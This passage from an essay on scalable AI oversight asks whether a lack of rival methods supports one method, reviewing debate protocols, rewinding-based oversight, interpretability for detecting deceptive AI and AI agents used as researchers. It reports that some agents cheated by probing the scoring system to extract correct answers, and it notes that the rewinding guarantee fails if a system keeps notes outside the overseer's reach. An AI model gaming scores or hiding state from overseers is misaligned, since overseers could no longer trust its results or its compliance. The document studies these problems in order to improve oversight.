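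Errors by the judge can make learning much worse. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but makes a number proportional to d × k if the judge errs in k rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, a learner can make only slightly more than k extra mistakes when k of those answers are false. So even debate, the most studied method, does not meet the training requirement in every case.

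### Specific protocols and the principle behind them

Oversight methods have rivals if each protocol counts separately. Besides debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions market making, self-critique and consultancy. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude and another offers arguments that would change the prediction. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer before a judge. The paper also cites a comparison across four games in which debate succeeded most often at a fixed gap in ability, but the methods it outperformed are still rivals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adds a model in which the human is an active player instead of a passive judge.

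*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a review by small random checks. To find out whether a conference schedule has conflicts, for example, an organiser checks one of its J requirements at random. If there is a conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it. The organiser accepts the schedule after enough successful checks and rejects it after the first failure. More checks protect better against false claims, but they also make it more likely that the organiser rejects a true claim by mistake. An organiser who makes a mistake in 2% of checks might accept a true claim only 36% of the time if it has to pass 50 of them.

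*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to supervise an AI agent while it is in use. The agent scores its possible actions by its own preferences. Several weaker overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, score the same actions and a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Each action receives a penalty that grows with the difference between its overseer scores and the fallback's. After each step, the penalty's weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm done on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the tolerated average harm and η sets the size of the change. If α is 0.05, one fully harmful action raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm will not exceed α in the long run. This guarantee depends on someone recognising harm after it occurs, and the method does not train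 the agent.

Many of these protocols share the principle of using AI help to extend human judgement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate this way. The principle has fewer rivals than any one protocol, but it has some.

Weak-to-strong training is one of them, because it doesn't improve the overseer's judgement, but it may not be sound. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the strong model improves further on its supervisor if training also encourages it to trust its own predictions, but the method has no way to detect a model that has generalised wrongly. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper, gave an example of bad generalisation in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow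 to answer factual questions without making racist statements. When DeepMind then trained it on poetry too, it readily wrote racist poems.

Researchers could also use interpretability, the study of a model's internals, to look for deception. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that this method is too unreliable to depend on for superintelligent systems. The best tools make errors, and researchers who find no deception cannot be sure that they didn't miss it. In a talk later that year, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that the team had given up trying to understand models completely and turned to work it can test on today's models.

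Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system or its output has a certain property. Developers already train models on mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that many other tasks have vague or subjective descriptions, so people still have to judge the results. A proof that a whole system will behave safely would avoid this problem. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, would ideally have such a proof before anyone builds superintelligence. It notes that some learning algorithms have asymptotic guarantees, which hold once training is long enough, but neural networks do not, and it does not plan to prove any for them. Formal verification is therefore said to fail the training requirement for the systems developers actually build.

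Nanda also lists not creating superintelligence as an option. This trivially fails the first requirement, because there would be no system more capable than its overseers. In Dawid's terms, it answers a different problem, whatever its merits.

The principle of using AI help is thus the better candidate for a No Alternatives Argument, but it is less useful to the safety team. As with the Higgs mechanism, support for the general idea is not support for any specific version, which is what the team has to build. Broadening the principle further, to "some procedure that leads overseers to correct verdicts", would not help, because that principle has no rivals by definition, so failing to find any would provide no evidence.

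### Eight years of debate protocols

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, which gives a second AI system a reason to point out flaws that people could not spot by themselves. In the recursive form, one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other picks one to attack. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. With perfect play, a judge who can do only fast computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly only over an astronomically long time.

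Perfect play requires unlimited computing power. In the interview, Irving recalls that Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people stand in for AI systems and debate physics questions before a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to present a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

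Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debater who falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. So the honest debater knows that one of the claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which one to attack.

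Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocol removes the assumption of unlimited computing power, so an honest debater with realistic resources can always win. It avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge, instead of dividing it step by step into smaller claims. For a large computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

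Prover-estimator debate (2025) removed the need to write everything out. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, an estimator gives each a probability, and the prover disputes one of the probabilities. The prover's reward depends on how wrong that probability turns out to be. The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, and the estimate is then off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01.

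Prover-estimator debate works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. It also guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. In the first version of the paper, a faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the revised paper of July 2026.

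The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published another protocol in October 2026. It covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. The first debater breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater can object that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual subclaims, and if the objection is correct, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities the protocol prescribes, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

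Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that is true if most published papers support it. The first debater says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, the debater must have lied about at least a sixth of all papers, which is a quarter of the papers cited as support. Checking one of those cited papers at random therefore exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/4. If the debater instead said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the outcome, and the second debater might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the second debater reject such a fragile argument.

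An argument's sensitivity, ρ, is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. In a debate with d levels, one run has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 1/64, so about 300 runs with one human judgement each would catch a false answer 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything at the lowest level would take about 970,000 judgements.

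Someone who said in 2019, 2024 or early 2026 that no debate protocol was better than the latest one might have been right about what researchers knew, but the claim would soon have been out of date. Whether the newer protocols are rivals of the older ones again depends on the level of comparison. They differ substantively in who has to find the error and how, but one can also see them as repairs to a single method. If they are repairs, the history undermines only arguments for a particular protocol, and a rival to debate itself would have to work without opposing debaters.

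### Oversight without a second debater

Such rivals appeared in 2026. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They use a single system, which has to prove its answer to the overseer. The proof works if the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it change. They consider this condition natural because people make mistakes anyway. They suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

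In a simplified version of the protocol, the system gives the judgement it says a person would make on each question in the task. If the final result is false, more than a fraction ε of these judgements must be wrong. The overseer asks a person to check a random sample of them. If ε is 5%, 60 checks would find a wrong judgement about 95% of the time. Other steps of the protocol prevent the system from changing the questions or its judgements once it knows which ones the overseer will check.

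Three months later, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) presented a more efficient version in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. An overseer who controls the computer can save the AI system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The system does not remember the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to the first. In an experiment that used a simple image classifier in place of human judgement, the overseer typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, while doing the largest task directly would have required about 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the overseer does not rewind.

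Neither method is better than debate in every respect. Li and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' protocol needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while debaters can break a problem down as they go. Both methods leave open whether training would produce a system that gives honest proofs. But they show that a truthful second debater is not essential.

### "The only game in town"

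String theorists and supporters of loop quantum gravity both claim that their theory has no alternatives. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, concludes from this that any theory, correct or not, has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that these assumptions may be wrong. He writes that scientists learn something solid when something challenges their assumptions, not when they hold on to them.

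In research on debate, the requirement that a proof "relativise" has played this role. A method relativises if it still works when the task depends on a black box, such as a person who answers questions but whose judgement nobody can write down as a program. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute maintained that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The classical results for a single prover do not relativise, and according to Chen and colleagues, this drove researchers towards debate. A proof even showed that no efficient single-prover method can relativise for all computations, so it would have been reasonable to conclude that debate was the only option.

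Chen and colleagues kept the requirement but no longer demanded that a method work for all computations. Guan and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the AI system remembers every question. Each change made a rival possible, and neither required a more powerful AI system or a new experiment.

Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that breaks a claim down in the same way, and learns about human judgement only by asking questions, needs on the order of ρ^d questions. This result is stronger than a failed search for rivals because it rules out protocols of this kind that need far fewer questions, including ones nobody has thought of. It doesn't rule out protocols that need a similar number, and it depends on treating human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to relax that assumption to make further progress, although they doubt that anyone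 could read human judgement like computer code.

Some alignment researchers have argued explicitly from a lack of alternatives. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was "the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards". The reasoning was that a deceptive AI system could easily fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so behavioural tests could not be a serious rival. Nanda now calls this an isolated demand for rigour, because people held behavioural tests to a strict standard and overlooked equally serious problems that would have made interpretability fail it too.

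In a footnote, however, Nanda makes a new argument of the same kind, that the "only way we might get high reliability" is to use AI systems that are not yet superintelligent, either to do research that leads to a breakthrough or to help with monitoring and oversight. This claim is easier to defend because it is about relying on AI help in general rather than on a particular technique.

Even there, the comparison with string theory is imperfect. Dawid and colleagues start with a theory that already satisfies the constraints and ask whether anything else does. Researchers disagree about whether any oversight method already satisfies its constraints. In a talk, Jacob Pfau of the AI Security Institute's alignment team presented the core problem as "existing methods are inadequate for scalable oversight" (Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*). Irving says that none of the methods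 people are using definitely work at scale, and that there is "a huge space of possible algorithms".

Researchers have not yet shown that any method meets the four requirements on a strict reading, though about a dozen meet them on a loose one. The No Alternatives Argument needs exactly one, and the safety team could get that number by adjusting the requirements until only its favoured method is left. The lack of rivals would then be a result of the adjustment and would not be evidence of how many methods could work. The team can guard against this by writing down its requirements before it compares methods, and by applying them to its own method as strictly as to the others.

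## Whether the search for rivals has been thorough

Suppose the safety team has written down strict requirements in advance, its own method meets them, and nobody has found another that does. As Dawid concedes, the search may still have failed because of the searchers' limits, not because few methods are possible. He also worries that, because string theory is so much harder than the theories physicists have tested successfully, they may have become worse at judging what alternatives are possible. Oversight researchers have a similar handicap, because they are designing methods for systems that will be more capable than they are.

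### A thin search and a thorough one

In the worked example, the search for rivals was equally likely to be easy or hard. If there were many rivals, an easy search had a 0.1 chance of finding none and a hard search had a 0.9 chance. A thin search counts as hard here, because difficulty depends on the number of searchers and their skill, tools and time. Suppose the team changes only the probability of a hard search.

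If that probability is 0.9, the overall chance of missing many rivals is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. After a failed search, the probability that the method works is

P(T|F) = (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.82) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 0.311 / 0.856 ≈ 0.36.

If the probability of a hard search is 0.1, the chance of missing many rivals falls to 0.18, and the same formula gives 0.209 / 0.344 ≈ 0.61.

| Probability of a hard search | Chance of missing many rivals | No rivals, after the failed search | Hard search, after the failed search | Method works, after the failed search |
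|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.70 |

The method starts at 0.34 in every row. The thin search adds about 0.02 and the thorough one about 0.27, more than eleven times as much, even though the method and the likely number of rivals are the same in both cases. Almost all of the argument's force therefore comes from the quality of the search. The team most needs to estimate the second column, the chance that these searchers would have found no rivals even if many existed.

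Even the thorough search does not meet the further condition that Dawid and colleagues set, because by their ratio measure it supports the claim that the search is hard more than it supports the method. The probability of a hard search rises from 0.10 to 0.27, a factor of 2.7, while the method's probability rises by a factor of only 1.8. In absolute terms the method gains more, with an increase of 0.27 against 0.17 for a hard search. Ratios favour claims that started out improbable, so the team would do better to look at the final probability of a hard search.

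### People, years and money

Dawid's premise requires an intense search over a considerable time, but he doesn't say how to measure intensity. A search is more likely to find any rivals that exist if many people take part for many years, start from different assumptions and work independently. It also helps if they gain something by finding a rival and if they publish their failed attempts.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The study is about how the field treats racial harm, but its counts also show what safety researchers work on. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Only 113 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were mainly about scalable oversight, or about 5% of safety papers and one in 600 of all papers. Interpretability,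 alignment training and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, together made up 72% of safety papers.

These numbers depend heavily on definitions. Silva uses a narrow one and assigns each paper only one main subject, so some work on oversight may be counted under alignment training. The count also leaves out 2026, when many of the newest oversight protocols appeared, and anything that researchers only posted online. *Brainrot* (2026), which searched conference papers for keywords, found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the total. Even if the true number of oversight papers were several times Silva's, oversight would still be a small specialty.

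Most of the search for rivals may also be very recent, even though Irving and colleagues proposed debate eight years ago, in 2018. Of the safety papers in Silva's count, 85% appeared in 2024 and 2025, and work on oversight may have grown at a similar rate.

Informal tallies for 2025 come to about 600 people in full-time technical safety work, roughly twice as many as in 2022. They cover organisations known for AI safety and miss many people at universities and in China. If staff were divided among subjects as Silva's papers are, about 30 of the 600 would work on oversight, but this is a rough guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and says the companies' investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error next to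 what they spend on making their systems more powerful.

Particle physicists have spent longer looking for rivals than alignment researchers have. They proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964 and discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, so they had almost half a century to think of alternatives. String theory had been an established approach for over three decades when Dawid wrote about it in 2017. The two experiments that found the Higgs boson had about 3,000 members each, although most of them were building detectors and analysing data, not looking for rival theories. A fair comparison would count only theorists, which would narrow the gap in numbers but not in years.

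A shortage of people matters most if it leaves known leads unexplored, as it does in alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) likewise calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety work, and adds that few organisations outside a handful of leading companies and academic groups can do difficult alignment work at the speed that production requires. If researchers know of promising directions that nobody has had time to try, it is too early to say that their search for rivals has failed.

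### Many searchers with the same assumptions

Adding searchers helps less if they think alike. Suppose there are many rivals and each of nine searchers has a 30% chance of finding one. If they search independently, the chance that all nine miss is 0.7^9, or about 0.04. In the worked example, finding no rival would then raise the method's probability from 0.34 to 0.80. If the nine think so similarly that either all of them find a rival or none does, the chance that all nine miss stays at 0.7 and the method's probability rises only to 0.38. Real research groups fall between these extremes.

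The best-known oversight proposals come from a small and overlapping group of people. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the 2018 papers on debate and iterated amplification. Leike was first author on the recursive reward modelling paper and later co-wrote the OpenAI paper that introduced weak-to-strong training. Three of these four proposals extend human judgement with AI help. They may share this principle because few others could work, or because their inventors had been talking to each other.

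Newer researchers often learn the subject from established ones. MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors, has supported several hundred people since 2021. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects on offer at MATS and three similar programmes in 2026, and describes them as the field's bets on how to train its next researchers. A newcomer who picks a project from a mentor's list usually starts with the mentor's view of the problem. This is a sensible way to train people quickly, but it increases the number of researchers more than the number of independent searches for rival proposals.

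Silva draws on Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety researchers as a community with common methods and overlapping funding networks. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. The links between the two fields depend on a handful of people. Ethics researchers are the nearest large group who start from different assumptions, though they would not necessarily have invented a better oversight protocol.

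Shared assumptions have already led researchers in this field to miss rival methods. Chen, Kalai and Xi found a method that needs no second debater only by relaxing a requirement that had steered other researchers towards debate. Anyone who had counted the years without such a method as a failed search would have overestimated the evidence that none existed.

In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, argues that scientists should build as many alternatives as possible to their favoured theory, especially when experiments are scarce. They should develop these alternatives until they could replace the favourite, not just tolerate or sketch them. Otherwise a theory may become dominant by chance, or because it got more attention before scientists had time to find its competitors' strengths. It then becomes part of the general education, and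 its critics have to argue in its terms.

By this standard, the search for oversight methods has been uneven. Researchers have developed several generations of debate protocols, proved theorems about them and run experiments. Market making has received far less attention. If it looks less promising than debate today, that may be partly because people have worked on it less.

### Rewards and unpublished failures

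Dawid mentions two career reasons for choosing a theory, neither of which has to do with its viability. A young physicist may work on the most popular theory because it offers the best job prospects, or on a less developed one because it offers a chance to lead. Alignment researchers have both incentives too. Machine learning conferences favor new methods with new names, which should encourage people to look for rivals.

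But they also like measurable improvements. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Researchers with a new way to reduce a model's flattery of its users can report a better score within weeks, while those working on how to supervise systems far beyond human ability can only score a method on a stand-in or prove a theorem about it. Researchers who want to publish therefore often have good reason to choose the first kind of project.

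Companies don't seem to offer much reward for inventing a rival either. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies may be using them without saying so. If they are not, someone who invents a rival to debate has no established product to improve on and no obvious customer.

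Failed attempts also leave few traces. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers typically publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that didn't. If someone spends a year on a new oversight method and then gives up, the published record is the same as if nobody had tried, so an outsider can't distinguish an intense search that failed from one that hardly took place. The search may be more thorough than it looks. A company may also have found a rival and kept it secret, in which case the search hasn't failed.

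The safety team still has to choose a number. Few people work on oversight, most of them started recently, and they have much in common, so a probability of a hard search below 0.5 would be difficult to defend, and 0.9 seems closer. In the worked example, the failed search then adds between 0.02 and 0.09 to the method's probability.

### AI systems as searchers

If the shortage is mainly one of researchers, AI systems could relieve it. They already do much of the work at the leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's research and development. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result.

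Agents of this kind can speed up the search for rival oversight methods by running experiments, but somebody must also decide what is worth trying.

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI systems can do that too. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of improving weak-to-strong training, with a small model as the weak teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct answers it closed, from 0 for none to 1 for all. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.5 means that the weak teacher's student is right 70% of the time.

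Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. They also found several methods that scored between 0.62 and 0.93. One of these keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the student already represents the data. The researchers call some of the ideas "alien" and say the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

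A week of human work on this task had therefore missed many better methods. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who were tuning old methods rather than trying to invent new ones. The new methods were also less general than their scores suggest. One worked on mathematics problems but failed on code. Another, among the agents' best ideas, improved a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, by only half a point, which is too small to distinguish from noise, though the researchers suspect that their own implementation was at fault. All of these methods are also ways of doing weak-to-strong training, so they could be counted either as rivals or as variants of one proposal.

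In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. They compared the results with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, and the human researchers closed 20%. However, the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

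In both studies, the agents used an automatic score to judge whether an idea had worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their ten problems because they could be scored this way, and contrast them with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. In the weak-to-strong study, the experimenters could compute the score only because they had the right answers. Agents searching for ways to supervise systems that nobody can check would have no such score for the real task, so their success on measurable problems may not carry over.

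Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Some of the agents that worked on weak-to-strong training extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the result. Researchers can catch this by testing a supposed discovery on new data. But the No Alternatives Argument depends on reports of finding nothing, and researchers have no equally simple way to check those, since the agent may have searched badly or given up early. The agents do automatically record every attempt, so a team could read the records to find out what a failed search had covered, which it usually can't do with human research.

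### Copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of a model, but they may amount to far fewer independent searchers. Wen and colleagues measured this by sorting the ideas of nine agents into eleven families. When all the agents had the same open instructions, they soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When each agent started with a different direction, their ideas stayed varied, and the group improved faster and reached higher scores. In preliminary tests, having Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance did not solve the problem, because the pool also leaned towards self-training.

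Chen, Wen and Kirchner found even stronger agreement. In 98% of their agents' methods for reducing flattery, the model learned from non-flattering answers it had written itself, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model to prefer some answers over others. The researchers attribute this agreement to the dominant literature on each problem. Agents that start by reading the same papers tend to reproduce the field's existing preferences, which a search for rivals is supposed to look beyond.

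The agents' scores kept rising even as their ideas became slightly less diverse, and starting them with human ideas made no difference. Refining a single good method can improve a score, but it does little to establish how many other methods exist. A team of agents could therefore score very well and still provide weak evidence for the No Alternatives Argument.

Human researchers were no more original than the agents in this study. A language model rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 for flattery and 42 for power-seeking, and the human ideas at 36 and 41. When the experimenters accepted only methods that the model judged sufficiently novel, the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66, and they scored as well as before or better on the main benchmarks. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. The agents could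 therefore find unusual methods that worked when they were required to look for them.

A safety team that uses AI systems to search for rivals could do the same, and could also use models from several developers. This would make the searches more independent, though not completely, since developers train their models on much of the same public text.

The team could also test its searchers on ten oversight problems that have already been solved, using searchers who have not seen the solutions, and count how often they come up with something as good. If they succeed nine times out of ten, the team might put the chance of missing rivals at 0.1, and a later search that found no rivals would raise the method's probability in the worked example to 0.70. If they succeed three times out of ten, the probability would rise only to 0.38. It is difficult to find problems whose solutions the searchers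 don't already know, since an AI model's training data may include any published solution.

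## What failed searches have been worth in other fields

One way to estimate how often searchers miss something that exists is to test them on solved problems. Another is to look at fields where people drew conclusions from a failed search and later learned whether they were right. Physics, cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires) all have such cases, and only some of those conclusions were right.

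### The Higgs mechanism and gravitational waves

The standard model of particle physics relies on gauge symmetries, mathematical symmetries that physicists need to calculate how particles interact. Writing the particles' masses directly into the equations destroys these symmetries. In 1964, several groups of physicists independently proposed a solution in which particles acquire their mass by interacting with an additional field, now called the Higgs field.

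Wolf sets out the reasoning that, according to Dawid, made physicists trust the Higgs mechanism. They needed quantum field theory to describe fast particles at very small scales. To get usable predictions from it, they needed renormalisable theories, and those needed gauge symmetry. Experiments had confirmed the results of each of these steps. For the last step, physicists relied on the lack of any other workable idea to conclude that gauge symmetry and massive particles could exist together only if something like the Higgs mechanism was at work. They were confident enough to spend decades and billions of dollars on the Large Hadron Collider, which detected the Higgs boson in 2012.

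This confidence was only in the general mechanism. Dawid and colleagues mention versions with one Higgs field and versions with several. If physicists had counted each version as a separate theory, there would have been plenty of rivals, and nobody could have argued from a lack of alternatives.

Physicists also had reasons to trust the Higgs mechanism besides the failed search for alternatives. Wolf notes that without it, the standard model describes some particles that have mass as massless. Many of the model's successful predictions before 2012 therefore already depended on the mechanism. The case is good evidence that a lack of alternatives can be informative when a well-tested theory tightly constrains what could fill a gap in it. It is weaker evidence about searches with looser constraints.

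Wolf's second favourable example is gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. Physicists argued for decades about whether general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, really predicts them. Once they agreed that it does, they searched for the waves for about twenty years and found nothing, but they stayed confident. In the 1970s, astronomers found indirect evidence in a pair of stars whose orbit was slowly shrinking, and in 2016 physicists announced the first direct detection. They had been right to give the early failures little weight, because the first detectors were not sensitive enough.

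### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws a much less favourable lesson from history. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when there were serious alternatives that nobody had thought of yet. Stanford infers that even the best theories, including today's, usually have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of. If he is right, failing to think of an alternative is poor evidence that none exists.

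Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, shows how an unconceived theory can distort even ordinary evidence. Suppose scientists give their theory a probability of 50%, its only known rival 30%, and all the theories nobody has thought of 20%. They then observe a result that had a 90% chance if their theory is right and a 10% chance if the rival is. They guess that it also had a 10% chance if the truth is something unconceived. The theory's probability rises to

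0.45 / (0.45 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.90.

Later, somebody writes down a new theory that accounts for the whole of the unconceived 20% and gives the result a 90% chance. The same observation now supports the old theory only to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.03 + 0.18) ≈ 0.68.

The first calculation depended on a guess about theories nobody had seen. Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the question of how to make this guess "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future history of science.

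Rowbottom's example of a premature conclusion is the study of tides. In the *Principia* of 1687, Newton explained several features of the tides by gravity. The oceanographer David Cartwright, whom Rowbottom quotes, writes that the explanation was so successful that few scientists in 18th-century Britain thought the tides worth further study. But the tide at a given port also depends on coastlines, the shape of the sea floor and the way water moves. Some of the relevant causes did not occur to anyone until much later, including Kelvin waves, which travel along coasts under the influence of the Earth's rotation. Mathematicians worked on Laplace's tidal equations for more than a century, and realistic solutions required large computers.

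Hardly any British scientists in the 18th century were looking for a better account of the tides than Newton's, because its success had ended the search. The lack of a better account therefore gave little support to Newton's. The example fits Stanford's argument only partly, because scientists never replaced gravity as the cause of tides. They had overestimated how much about the tides it explained.

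One reply to Stanford from defenders of today's theories is that new theories usually keep what made the old ones successful. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but Newton's still gives accurate predictions for bridges and most spacecraft. This reply supports Dawid's argument, which is about viability within a stated range of tests. A theory can have a better, unconceived successor and still pass every test in that range. Stanford's historical examples therefore count more heavily against a theory's truth than against its viability.

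Another reply is that scientists are now far more numerous and better equipped, so they should miss less than their predecessors did. This is plausible in general, but the cryptography and complexity theory cases below weaken it, because modern specialists missed something in those cases too.

One can also object to the inference from past theories to present ones. Rowbottom agrees that this inference is dubious and offers a version of the argument without it. This version assumes only that there were many serious unconceived alternatives in the past. Anyone confident in a current theory then has to explain why its probability would not change much if all the unconceived alternatives became known. The No Alternatives Argument is one attempt to explain this, and it depends on how likely the searchers were to miss a rival.

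### Codes that nobody had broken

Cryptography is the closest parallel to overseeing AI with an untested method, because a cryptographic scheme is meant to protect people against an adversary who may be more capable than anyone who has tested it. Cryptographers can rarely prove that a scheme is secure, so they publish it and invite other experts to attack it. Cryptographers begin to trust the scheme if the attacks fail for long enough.

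HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is a recent case in which that trust was misplaced. Digital signatures let a browser check, for example, that it is communicating with an authentic website. HAWK's designers submitted it to a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in 2022 to find signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. It reached the third round after two years of expert review.

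In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to get the promised security, and HAWK would lose much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

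The weakness was a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK uses. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme, so experts knew where to look. But after two years of review, they still had not settled whether one could be found in HAWK's case. One copy of the model working on the attack rejected the key idea as infeasible before another copy made it work.

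Reviewers have found flaws in other schemes late. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, is an example of a scheme that has held. Few encryption methods have received as much scrutiny, and after 25 years nobody has a practical attack on the full cipher. The version that Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds. Researchers test it by attacking weaker versions with fewer rounds, and the model Mythos Preview improved an attack on the seven-round version. It made the attack between 200 and 800 times faster, but an attacker would still need the encrypted form of 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect.

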